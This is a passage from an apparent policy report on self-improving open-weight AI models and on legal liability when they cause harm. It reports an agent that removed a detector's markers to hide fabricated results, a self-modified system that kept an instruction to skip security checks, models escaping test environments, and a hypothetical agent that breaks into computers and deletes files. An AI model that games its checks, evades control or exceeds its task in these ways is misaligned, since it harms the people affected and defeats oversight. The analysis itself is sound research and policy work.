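| Route | What it needs | What it leaves behind | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the harness and memory | Access to a model and perhaps a few thousand dollars | Text and code that anyone can copy; the weights stay the same | Several experiments |
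| Further training on self-generated data | The weights and anything from a few chips to several hundred | A new model | Experiments on small models; one company's claim about a large one |
| Training a successor from scratch | Thousands of chips for weeks or months | A new model that shares no weights with the old one | No known case |

### Improving the harness and memory

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that rewrites its own harness, began in 2025 as a simple coding agent. In each round, Jenny Zhang and colleagues picked a version from an archive, showed it records of tasks it had failed and let it edit its own code. They tested the new version and added it to the archive if it still worked. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%, and 30.7% of a second programming benchmark, up from 14.2%. The underlying model never changed. The gains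 were smaller when the researchers prevented the agent from changing the part that makes the edits, which suggests that the agent had also become better at improving itself.

Such experiments can be cheap. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes a similar agent, SICA, which edited its own code 15 times. Its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, for about $7,000 in fees to model providers. SICA ran on hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so this kind of self-improvement does not require published weights. Published weights remove the provider, who could otherwise notice the self-improvement loop and close the account.

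Recursa, a system from Alibaba, is a better test of whether a model can improve outside the laboratory that made it. In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the system with Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Flash and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a competitor's open-weight model. They tested both on the files of an invented law firm, with 9,288 documents and 250 questions. Recursa learned from 150 of the questions, and the researchers kept the other 100 for the final test.

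The same model answers the questions and improves the system. It first reads the firm's documents, writes notes on where to find things and practises on questions it makes up. Several copies then split the training questions, attempt them, study the failures and edit the system's instructions and skills. They keep an edit only if it fixes failures without making previously passing answers fail. Another copy merges the edits and records what it has learned about the process. The weights and the harness stay fixed.

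An answer passes only if it meets every criterion for that question. On the 100 test questions, the pass rates were:

| Stage | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 30% | 35% |
| After reading the documents and practising | 33% | 34% |
| After learning with a single learner | 43% | 37% |
| After learning with several learners | 55% | 46% |

In one test question, the firm wanted its latest signed merger agreement with a "no-shop" clause, which stops a seller from looking for other buyers. Before learning, the Qwen model accepted only clauses with that exact heading and chose the wrong agreement. Afterwards, it also looked for clauses headed "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", read what they restricted, and found a later agreement.

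The strict pass mark makes the improvement look larger than it was. The average share of criteria met rose only from 80% to 84% for the DeepSeek model and from 83% to 84% for the Qwen model, so Recursa mostly learned to complete answers that were already nearly right. With 100 test questions, each pass rate has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. DeepSeek's 25-point gain is too large to attribute to chance, but Qwen's 11-point gain is less certain.

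The loop also stopped helping early. It ran for five rounds, but the reported scores come from the second round for DeepSeek and the first for Qwen. DeepSeek scored higher in the first round than in the second on the training questions (51% against 49%) but lower on the test questions (48% against 55%). An operator who could see only the training scores would have preferred the first round to the second and ended up with the weaker system. Recursa also relied on a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Max, to judge every answer against criteria that came with the benchmark.

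After the first round, the DeepSeek version had accumulated 32 skills, stored mostly as text. Anyone could load such files into another copy of the model, and a compute threshold would not detect the change.

Alibaba presents this kind of improvement as a feature of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, or weights. The company says the model can build "a harness that upgrades itself" (Fortune, 2026). In Alibaba's own demonstration, the model spent 16 days building a programming tool called oh-my-cli. The model turned users' requests into tasks, wrote and tested the code, and made 265 sets of changes without human help, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026). Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026) calls the tool a "self-evolving agent framework". The number of changes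 shows that the model can work alone for a long time, but it is a poor measure of the tool's quality.

### Further training and Alibaba's 33 rounds

Changing the weights can build a new skill into the model itself. In a typical loop, the model invents or collects problems, a checker scores its attempts to solve them, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the weights. The changed model then begins the next round.

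A-Evolve-Training ran such a process on a model with 30 billion weights. Pu and colleagues also describe MASS, which alternated between revising its way of working and retraining the 27-billion-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. The retrained model then did the tasks, proposed the next improvements and judged the results. MASS completed only two cycles, too few to tell whether the gains would have continued.

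Alibaba (2026) made a much bigger claim in a press release of 22 September, saying that Qwen3.8-Max had completed 33 cycles of improvement in over a month of fully automated runs. According to the release, the model designed the training process, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site covering Alibaba's conference, reported "zero participation" by people and 33 "effective" rounds, which leaves open how many other rounds failed. IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) contrasts this with the usual process, in which researchers find a problem, prepare data, train once, release the model and then start again with a new manual analysis.

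The model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba credits the gain to both autonomous training optimisation and post-training techniques. IT之家 also lists self-improvement, post-training and other techniques as joint causes. The 33 rounds may therefore have produced anywhere from hardly any to nearly all of the five-point gain. To measure their contribution, Alibaba would have to train the same starting model with the other techniques alone and compare the results. The company is also the only source for the claim that no people took part.

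The scores are easy to misread because the index has changed. In August, The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gave the original model 56 points. In November, the directory Enterprise DNA relayed a score of 33.7 for the version that Alibaba released on 2 September. The 40 and 45 evidently belong to a different scale from the 56, since the model almost certainly did not get worse. It is also unclear whether the 2 September version is the one that scored 45.

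Alibaba published a text-only version of the original weights on Qwen's Hugging Face page in August. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max-0902 for coding, agents and vision* reports that the September version was available only through Alibaba's hosted service at release. It is uncertain whether Alibaba has since published the improved weights. Outsiders can start from the same model as Alibaba did, but they may not be able to examine the result. They would also have to work out much of the method themselves, because Alibaba had not disclosed its training data or methods in August, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

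Even if the claim is entirely accurate, the 33 rounds took place inside the laboratory that made the model, on that laboratory's chips. A smaller demonstration is closer to what an outside group might attempt. Alibaba gave Qwen3.8-Max a research paper on choosing training data, but no code. In about five days the model ran 33 training jobs (unrelated to the 33 rounds), reproduced the paper's six main results and tested 18 ideas of its own. Its best method beat the paper's by 2.7 percentage points on a mathematics test, The Decoder reports. The test has 30 problems, so the gain amounts to less than one problem, and reproducing the results was probably more impressive.

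### The hardware an outsider would need

A large open-weight model is free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, Xinhua reports. Compressing each one to 4 bits, or half a byte, gives

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. An operator would need 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or five of the newer kind with 288 gigabytes, merely to hold the model. Answering questions takes further memory. Slower storage can hold the weights more cheaply, but the model then runs so slowly that a loop with thousands of attempts becomes impractical.

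Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common method needs about 16 bytes for each weight, because the training program also stores a more precise copy of the weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. For Kimi K3 this comes to about 45 terabytes, the memory of 560 of the smaller chips. Another method freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, which needs far less memory but usually changes the model less.

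A smaller model, with 27 billion weights, occupies 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Full training by the common method would need about 430 gigabytes, or six 80-gigabyte chips, plus some working memory. A university group or a small company can afford that, so further training outside the big laboratories is already practical for small models. Training the largest models is still too expensive for most people, but a well-funded company or a government can afford it.

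Training a successor from scratch requires far more computation. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 FLOP for each active parameter and each token, a fragment of text. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion of its parameters for any one token. Alibaba has not disclosed how much text it used, so suppose that a similar model needs 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 9.5 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

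If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish the training run in about 50 days. The 18 chips that can hold Kimi K3 would need about 75 years. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after four years the same 18 chips could train an equally capable model in just under a year, though frontier models would have improved by then. These estimates exclude the failed experiments that come before a successful run.

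No open-weight model is known to have trained a successor in this way. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system, even at the frontier, that designs its own successor. For now, an outsider who wants a much better base model has to wait for a laboratory to release one.

### Why the loops level off

Besides compute, a self-improvement loop needs a way to check whether a change has made the system better, and a weak checker can reward the wrong thing. Alibaba had an earlier model, Qwen3.7-Max, watch training runs for cheating, such as copying correct answers from a public website. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code*, the model flagged 1,618 cases in 13,952 attempts, or about one for every nine. The total rose each time the model wrote a new detection rule, so the earlier rules had been missing many cases.

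One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine also cheated when its developers scored it on whether it had made up the results of its software tools. It removed the markers that the detector relied on, which raised its score without fixing the fabrication.

Such problems can get worse when the model writes its own tests. Pu and colleagues cite work in which a model's reviews of code became more favourable while the code got worse. In another experiment, one part of a system set problems and another solved them, and the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers. A frontier developer can check for this with paid experts, private tests and feedback from millions of users. Most people who download a model have none of these, and that lack may hold them back as much as a shortage of chips.

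Mistakes can also pass from one version to the next. In one experiment, researchers planted misleading tasks in the benchmark of a self-modifying system called Hyperagents. The system added a standing instruction to skip a security check, and later versions inherited it. Those versions wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. If each round had a 5% chance of introducing a lasting error like this, the chance of at least one in 33 rounds would be 82% (1 − 0.95^33).

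Models can also lose variety. When developers replace real training data with a model's own output, rare patterns disappear first, so the next model has fewer of them to learn from. The system then fails on unusual cases, and the tests it generates no longer include them. Keeping real examples in the training data reduces the loss. An outsider can do that fairly easily because a lot of real text is public, so loss of variety is probably a less serious limit than weak feedback.

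Some apparent self-improvement is the result of more attempts. Pu and colleagues report that agents which evolve their own programs can lose their advantage over a simple search when both get the same feedback and computing budget. The operator still gets a better answer by paying for more attempts, but the system has not become better at finding answers. In the growth equation, such a loop also slows if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than research effort.

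None of these limits puts a fixed ceiling on progress. Loops tend to last longest where results can be checked easily and reliably, as in some programming and chip design. In one of Alibaba's tests, Qwen3.8-Max reduced a circuit from 8,298 logic gates to 678 over roughly 500 rounds. According to The Decoder, Alibaba says the model was still making deep structural changes after hundreds of rounds. That is far more rounds than Recursa could use, probably because software can count gates exactly, while legal answers are much harder to judge.

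An outside loop can also restart after it levels off. When a laboratory publishes a better model, an operator can move the old harness and notes to it. In tests of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the improved harness also helped other models. A group with little compute may therefore keep improving its system for years without a self-sustaining loop, as long as others keep publishing new weights.

### Operators and uncontrolled copies

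In all these experiments, somebody started the loop, paid for the computers and could switch them off. An authority may be able to find such an operator through a cloud provider's records, but that would not settle whether the operator is liable for the result. An uncontrolled copy would operate with nobody directing it or able to stop it. It would have to obtain computers, by paying for them or taking them over, and keep running despite attempts to shut it down. To improve itself, it would also need enough spare computing capacity to run experiments.

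The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for the separate skills this would require. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best models' success rate in simplified, closed test environments rose from about one in twenty in 2023 to more than half in 2025. The models did better on the early steps than on the later ones, and the institute thought that an attempt under real conditions was unlikely to succeed. Models have become more capable since then, so these results probably understate what the best ones can do now. The tests measure whether a model can carry out such steps, not whether it would try to.

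The hardware requirements offer some protection. A copy of Kimi K3 would need a rack of expensive chips, and their owner would probably notice the load or the bill. A 27-billion-weight model could go unnoticed on an ordinary computer, but it would be much less capable. This protection will weaken as small models improve.

A careless operator is a more immediate concern than a copy that escapes by itself. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 essay, points out that most research on controlling AI assumes an organisation that takes at least basic precautions. Anyone can download an open-weight model, including people who take none. Researchers whom the essay's author interviewed in 2024 were less worried because they expected dangerous behaviour to appear first in the more capable models inside the laboratories, which would give the world time to stop publishing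 weights before open models caught up.

The essay replies that a laboratory might keep such behaviour secret, that experts have not agreed on what would count as a warning, and that one developer who continues to publish would be enough for the risk to remain. OpenAI's incident in July 2026 partly supports both sides. The behaviour appeared first at a frontier laboratory and became public within days, but the public learned of the attack because Hugging Face, the target, disclosed it. OpenAI could also contain its agents, whereas the developer of a downloaded model could not.

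## Who is accountable for a self-improving open-weight model?

An invented case makes it easier to compare the laws that might apply. Company A, based outside the EU, trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights in January 2027. The download is free, but A hopes it will bring customers to its paid cloud service. B, a small European company, runs a loop in which the model produces training data, retrains itself on it and grades the result. Each round takes 10^24 FLOP. B publishes the final version for free under its own name to advertise its consulting business.

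C, a marketing firm, downloads B's version and runs it as an agent on computers rented from D, a cloud company. C asks the agent to gather information about competitors. The agent breaks into other people's computers and deletes files. A home user pays €8,000 to have her files restored, and an engineering firm loses drawings worth €2 million.

The developer, modifier, operator or host might owe compensation. The liable party may not have enough money to pay it, and a party that does may have no way to stop the agent.

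### The open-source exemption in the AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, which is roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A is a provider even though it is based abroad and charges nothing for the download. If A uploads the weights to another company's download site, the provider is still A, not the site.

Open-source providers have fewer duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply documentation to companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and explain the model's architecture and use, and its licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without paying. A research-only licence does not qualify,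 nor does one that requires companies with many users to make a separate agreement. Even a provider that qualifies must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

A cannot use the exemption, because its model's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A has all of a provider's duties, including appointing a representative, unless it persuades the Commission that its model is less capable than expected for its compute.

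Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from A, evaluate the model and order A to withdraw it from the market. It can also fine A up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these measures would compensate the home user for the files.

### When B becomes a provider

Most people who adapt a model do not become providers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use compute as an indicator and set the threshold at one third of the original training compute. For A's model this is

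5 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.67 × 10^25 FLOP.

After 16 rounds B has used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the 17th round takes it over the threshold. This assumes that B has to add up the compute from all its rounds, which the guidelines do not specify. They refer to the compute used for "the modification", which could mean one round or all of them.

| Reading of the rule | When someone becomes a provider |
|---|---|
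| Each round is a separate modification | Never, since a round uses only 6% of the threshold |
| B adds up its own rounds | B, in its 17th round |
| Everyone's rounds count together | Whoever runs the 17th round since A's release |
| B can neither find out nor estimate A's compute, and adds up its rounds | B, in its 4th round |

Adding up B's own rounds is the most sensible reading. Otherwise anyone could avoid the rule by saving the model, stopping and starting again. The guidelines also treat all of the original provider's work on a model as one, so it would be odd to split up a modifier's work.

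The guidelines give less support for adding up rounds by different parties. Suppose B stops after ten rounds and another company runs ten more on B's version. The model has then had 2 × 10^25 FLOP of retraining, but each company has used less than a third of A's compute. The guidelines don't require the second company to count B's retraining. They also leave open whether the second company's "original model" is A's or B's.

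The last row of the table comes from a fallback rule. If someone modifying a model with systemic risk cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP. Duties can therefore begin much sooner for those who modify a model whose developer keeps its compute secret.

A loop can also create systemic risk where there was none. If A had used only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it could have claimed the open-source exemption. B's third round would then have taken B past a third of A's compute. It would also have taken the model's total past 10^25 FLOP, because the guidelines count the compute used to produce any weights that a new training run starts from.

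The guidelines' method of counting compute assumes that people do the research. It includes compute used to produce private training data, even data that B throws away, but not evaluations. It also excludes exploratory research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". In B's loop the model itself learns from the failed experiments, so B could not easily rely on that exclusion.

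*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists other weaknesses of a compute threshold. A company can stop fine-tuning just below the threshold, and a small amount of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards falls far below it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that the guidelines never clearly define "model", so it is uncertain whether the rules cover some modified models.

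Once B is a provider, it has much the same duties for its version as A has for the original, but its technical documentation need only cover its own changes. Until then, A is the only provider. The guidelines justify the threshold by saying that A cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that A should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A would struggle to do that if B has run 16 automated rounds and A does not know that B exists.

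### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The home user's best claim in Europe is under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. She has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If A had published its weights in autumn 2026, the 1985 rules would apply to A's version, while B's version could fall under the new ones. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) expects the two regimes to run side by side for some time. A directive binds companies only through national law, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other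 member states had published drafts.

Software now counts as a product, whether downloaded or used over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The Directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that model weights are also only information. That argument looks weak, because the weights determine what the software does when it runs, but no court has yet had to decide it under the new rules.

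The home user can claim her €8,000 because the Directive covers the destruction of data that a person does not use professionally, including the cost of restoring it. But the Directive protects only natural persons, so the engineering firm cannot claim its €2 million. For the same reason, Hugging Face could not have used the Directive against OpenAI in July 2026, even if the new rules had already applied.

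An injured person can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The home user would not have to explain how the model works internally.

### Who counts as the manufacturer?

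The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of ...". Putting software on an open repository does not in itself count as commercial activity, but supply can be commercial even if it is free. A and B both publish weights to win business, so a court would probably not exempt them. It probably would exempt a group of volunteers. If a company then built the volunteers' model into a product and sold it, the company, not the volunteers, would be liable for the model's defects.

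Even if A is a manufacturer, it can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the model. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within its control. Under the Directive, a modification by someone else is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. An open licence expressly authorises everyone to modify the model, so on a literal reading A would be responsible for whatever B's loop produced.

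A has a reasonable answer. Under the Directive's introductory text, a manufacturer does not consent to another company's component merely by making it technically possible to connect one. The text's example of consent is a smart-appliance maker that accepts another company's updates for its appliances, a much closer relationship than a licence open to anyone. A court would probably require more than a general licence to find consent, because otherwise every commercial open-source developer would be liable for strangers' changes. But the introductory text concerns components and technical possibilities, while A expressly permitted others to modify the model itself, so A cannot be sure of winning.

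B is in a weaker position. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. B would probably count as one anyway, since it developed its version and published it under its own name. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. This definition has no compute threshold, and the European Commission says that its AI Act guidelines apply only to that Act. Someone who removes a model's refusals through fine-tuning could therefore be liable as a manufacturer even if the run used too little compute to make them a provider under the AI Act.

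Under the definition, the more thoroughly A's risk assessment describes self-improvement loops, the more easily B can argue that its changes were foreseen and therefore not substantial.

Once B is a manufacturer, it has few defences. A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product it did not change. Someone who replaced a car's brakes could use this defence if the engine was faulty, but B would struggle to because its loop adjusted weights throughout the network. B would have a better chance if it had frozen A's weights and trained only a small add-on. B could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

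Under the Directive, courts must consider a product's ability to learn after its release, and a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. If B had published the loop as well as the weights, and C's copy had continued to retrain itself, B could not easily have blamed any harm on the later rounds of retraining. When continuous learning changes a product substantially, the Directive treats the result as newly put on the market at that moment, which restarts the ten years within which a victim must normally sue.

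If A and B are both liable, the home user can claim the whole €8,000 from either, and C's part in the harm does not reduce what they owe her. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, its authorised representative in the EU is also liable. The AI Act requires A to appoint a representative because A cannot use the open-source exemption, so she probably has a defendant in the EU and may not have to sue abroad.

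C did not make or sell the model, so C is not liable under the Directive. D rented out computers, a service the Directive does not cover. The engineering firm would have to sue under national law and, in most countries, prove that someone was at fault.

### The European dispute over a new liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made such fault claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, describes the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat from regulation that followed the American example.

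The European Parliament debated on 22 October 2026 whether to bring the proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm in the same way as other manufacturers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it do not apply yet.

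The phone-charger comparison mostly describes what the Product Liability Directive will do anyway. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger, since a model can cause harm before anyone puts it on the market, as OpenAI's agents did. Kokalari's answer does not help the engineering firm, because the AI Act regulates providers and does not compensate victims. A new law would be most useful if it covered harm to businesses and harm caused during development.

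### Negligence in American law

In the United States, the victims would rely mainly on state law. Some courts have begun to apply product liability to software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but that early ruling does not bind other courts. The more familiar claim is negligence, which requires the victim, whether a person or a company, to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. But many states do not compensate purely financial losses, so the engineering firm would have to argue that deleted drawings are damaged property.

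Under a formula Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose A skipped a $2 million test that would have cut the chance of a $1 billion loss by half a percentage point. The test was worth $5 million, so A was careless to skip it. In practice nobody knows these probabilities for a new model, and a jury would have to compare A's conduct with what other developers do.

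A would argue that it could not have foreseen the break-in and that B and C caused it. American courts generally reject this defence when the other person's act was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. A person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground cannot blame the child who fires it. If A never tested whether a little retraining would make its model dangerous, B's retraining is the risk that A ignored.

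Recent events make some of this harm easy to foresee. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) notes that people can strip the safeguards from some open models within minutes, and that researchers saw the open-weight model Kimi K3 escape its test environment. After 2026, a developer can hardly claim that it never imagined an agent escaping. But each round of B's loop helps A's defence, because the final model resembles A's less and may have abilities that no reasonable test of the original would have revealed.

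California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This applies to A, B and C, but probably not to D, which only rented out computers.

Under AB 316, the victim still has to prove the claim, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to other people's fault. So although B cannot argue that the loop acted on its own, it can still argue that nobody could have predicted what 17 unsupervised rounds would produce. The best reply is that B was careless in choosing to leave them unsupervised.

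Open licences usually state that the developer supplies the model "as is" and accepts no liability. Such a clause may protect A if B or C sues, though courts often refuse to apply it to deliberate harm or gross negligence. It does not bind the home user or the engineering firm, who never agreed to it. In the EU, the Directive prohibits manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

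A licence that prohibits dangerous uses gives little protection either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited military use. A prohibition may help A show that it did not approve of what C did, but A cannot enforce it against someone it cannot identify.

### When nobody can find the operator

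Now suppose C rented D's computers under a false name and has disappeared. Or suppose the agent rented more computers with stolen money and kept running after C closed its account. In both cases the victims have lost the person best placed to prevent the harm.

The home user can still claim from A or B under the Directive, but she must first find out which model broke into her computer. The best evidence is probably in D's records. The Directive's disclosure rules cover only defendants, so national law determines whether D must hand the records over. She has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and whom she can hold liable. Her claim normally ends if she has not sued after ten years.

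She may also find a defendant who cannot pay. If B is bankrupt and A proves that the defect arose in B's loop, she gets nothing from either. The Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such victims, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

In the United States, how much a victim can collect can depend on how the state divides liability. Suppose a jury puts a loss at $2 million and attributes 70% of the fault to C, 20% to B and 10% to A. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the victim can collect at most $600,000 from A and B while C is missing. In a state where any defendant may have to pay for all of them, A could owe the full $2 million. California applies this rule to economic losses but limits each defendant to its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

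If the victim cannot tell which of many modified versions caused the harm, an unusual precedent might help. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, although she could not say whose pills they were, and divided liability by market share. That was fair because every maker sold the same drug, but modified versions of A's model could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

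The table sets out who could do what for the home user under EU law if C were still reachable.

| Party | Liable to her? | Able to pay? | Able to stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Disputed; depends on control and on when the defect arose | Yes | No, it has no access to the copy |
| B, modifier | Probably, as a manufacturer | Perhaps not, if many people claim | No, once it has published the weights |
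| C, operator | Only if at fault under national law | Up to the limits of a small firm | Yes, while it controls the agent |
| D, host | Usually not, unless it ignores a warning | Yes | Yes, on its own computers |

If C disappears, D is the only party left that can stop the agent, and D is also the least likely to be liable.

### Who should pay?

One proposal is to make the AI system itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. This would do little for victims, because the system has no money. If the law required someone else to fund it, the arrangement would amount to insurance. Making the system liable could also let companies shift their losses onto an entity with few assets. An AI system is hard to treat as a single person, since a thousand copies may run at once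 and each round of retraining replaces it with a slightly different system.

The opposite approach is to make the first developer liable for every model derived from its weights. A is easy to find, can probably pay, and makes the last decision that can prevent the weights from spreading. But A would be liable for risks that strangers create. A's training used about 75% of the compute behind B's 17-round version, yet the dangerous behaviour could have come entirely from the last round, which used 1.5%. Unlimited liability would also favour the richest developers and encourage others to publish through companies with no assets.

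A fairer rule would make A liable for dangers that appear after cheap and predictable changes, such as removing the refusals or running a few rounds of retraining. B would be liable for dangers added by extensive retraining. Courts would have to decide how much retraining counts as extensive, but the rule could require A to show that it had tested how its model behaves after modification, since it could have done so before release.

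In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. He would have courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Victims would not have to make the difficult argument about what a reasonable developer would have tested, and developers would have a reason to take precautions that courts would not think to require.

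Weil's more original proposal deals with harm too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $50 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $50 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Ordinary liability therefore gives it only a twentieth of the proper incentive to be careful.

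Weil would make up the difference through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. If the release also has a 5% chance of causing such a case, damages of $19 billion would add the missing $950 million to the developer's expected costs. The developer would then have a financial reason to prevent a catastrophe it could never pay for.

The arithmetic is sound, but courts would struggle to estimate the numbers that go into it. Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and the damages would differ by the same factor. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss, so the damages for a small incident would be far below $19 billion. Even without punitive damages, strict liability would help with ordinary accidents. It would work less well against B, which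 may go bankrupt over a much smaller claim.

Compulsory insurance would address B's lack of money. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the loop before covering it and to charge more if nobody reviewed the rounds. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are almost none for self-improving models. One flaw in a popular model could also cause thousands of claims at once. Policies would need a limit, and the victims or the state would bear any loss above it.

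Insurance also fails when the operator is unknown. Motor insurance has the same problem with hit-and-run drivers, so every EU country has a body that compensates their victims, usually with money from insurers. Commercial AI developers and cloud companies could finance a similar fund. A levy of 0.1% on €100 billion of revenue would raise €100 million a year, which would easily cover the two victims here but not a catastrophe. Such a fund is the only proposal that reliably pays the home user when C is missing and B is bankrupt. But careful companies would pay for careless ones, so the fund should supplement liability and be able to recover its money from anyone later found responsible.

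### Who should be able to stop it?

Compensating people for harm does not stop the agent that caused it. In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Developers control training and release, download sites can check where files come from, and product builders decide which tools a model can reach and which actions need approval. Users should answer for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars have separate duties.

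This suits most of the case well. C gave the agent access to the internet and could have blocked it from entering other people's systems. B could have reviewed each round before starting the next. The National Law Review article suggests making such duties concrete by having a company name a senior person who answers for an autonomous system and has the authority to pause it. The company would also document a human's approval before a model modifies itself. If B had done this, a court could see who had allowed the 17th round and what that person knew.

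The principle is less helpful when nobody is in control. A copy that pays for its own computers has no product builder to set its permissions and no user to blame. The Drupal founder accepts that, for a sufficiently dangerous model, the release may be the last moment anyone has meaningful control. In that case, A would be accountable under his own principle, even though A had no part in the later events.

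D still controls its own machines. Lawmakers could require hosts to verify who rents large amounts of computing power, keep basic records for a fixed period and suspend an agent promptly after a credible report that it is attacking others. D would not have to read all its customers' work, which would be expensive and intrusive. It would be liable if it ignored a report, but not if it acted in time. These duties would also give the home user the records she needs to identify the model.

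Suspending the agent would not delete the weights, and C could start another copy elsewhere. MacCarthy argues that authorities can still do a great deal through large download sites and cloud companies, because driving a dangerous model underground makes it unattractive to ordinary businesses. He was defending a ban on models that fail a safety review, but the argument applies equally to stopping an agent that has already caused harm. Duties on hosts would not cover a small model on someone's gaming computer, or a data centre in a country that ignores foreign orders. For the data centre, MacCarthy proposes cooperation between governments, particularly with China.

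## How far do open-weight models lag behind the frontier?

The harm that an uncontrolled copy of an open-weight model can do depends on how capable the model is, and the best hosted models have so far been more capable than any the public can download. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind. The estimates differ partly because the gap varies by skill and partly because researchers define catching up in different ways.

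### How to measure a lag

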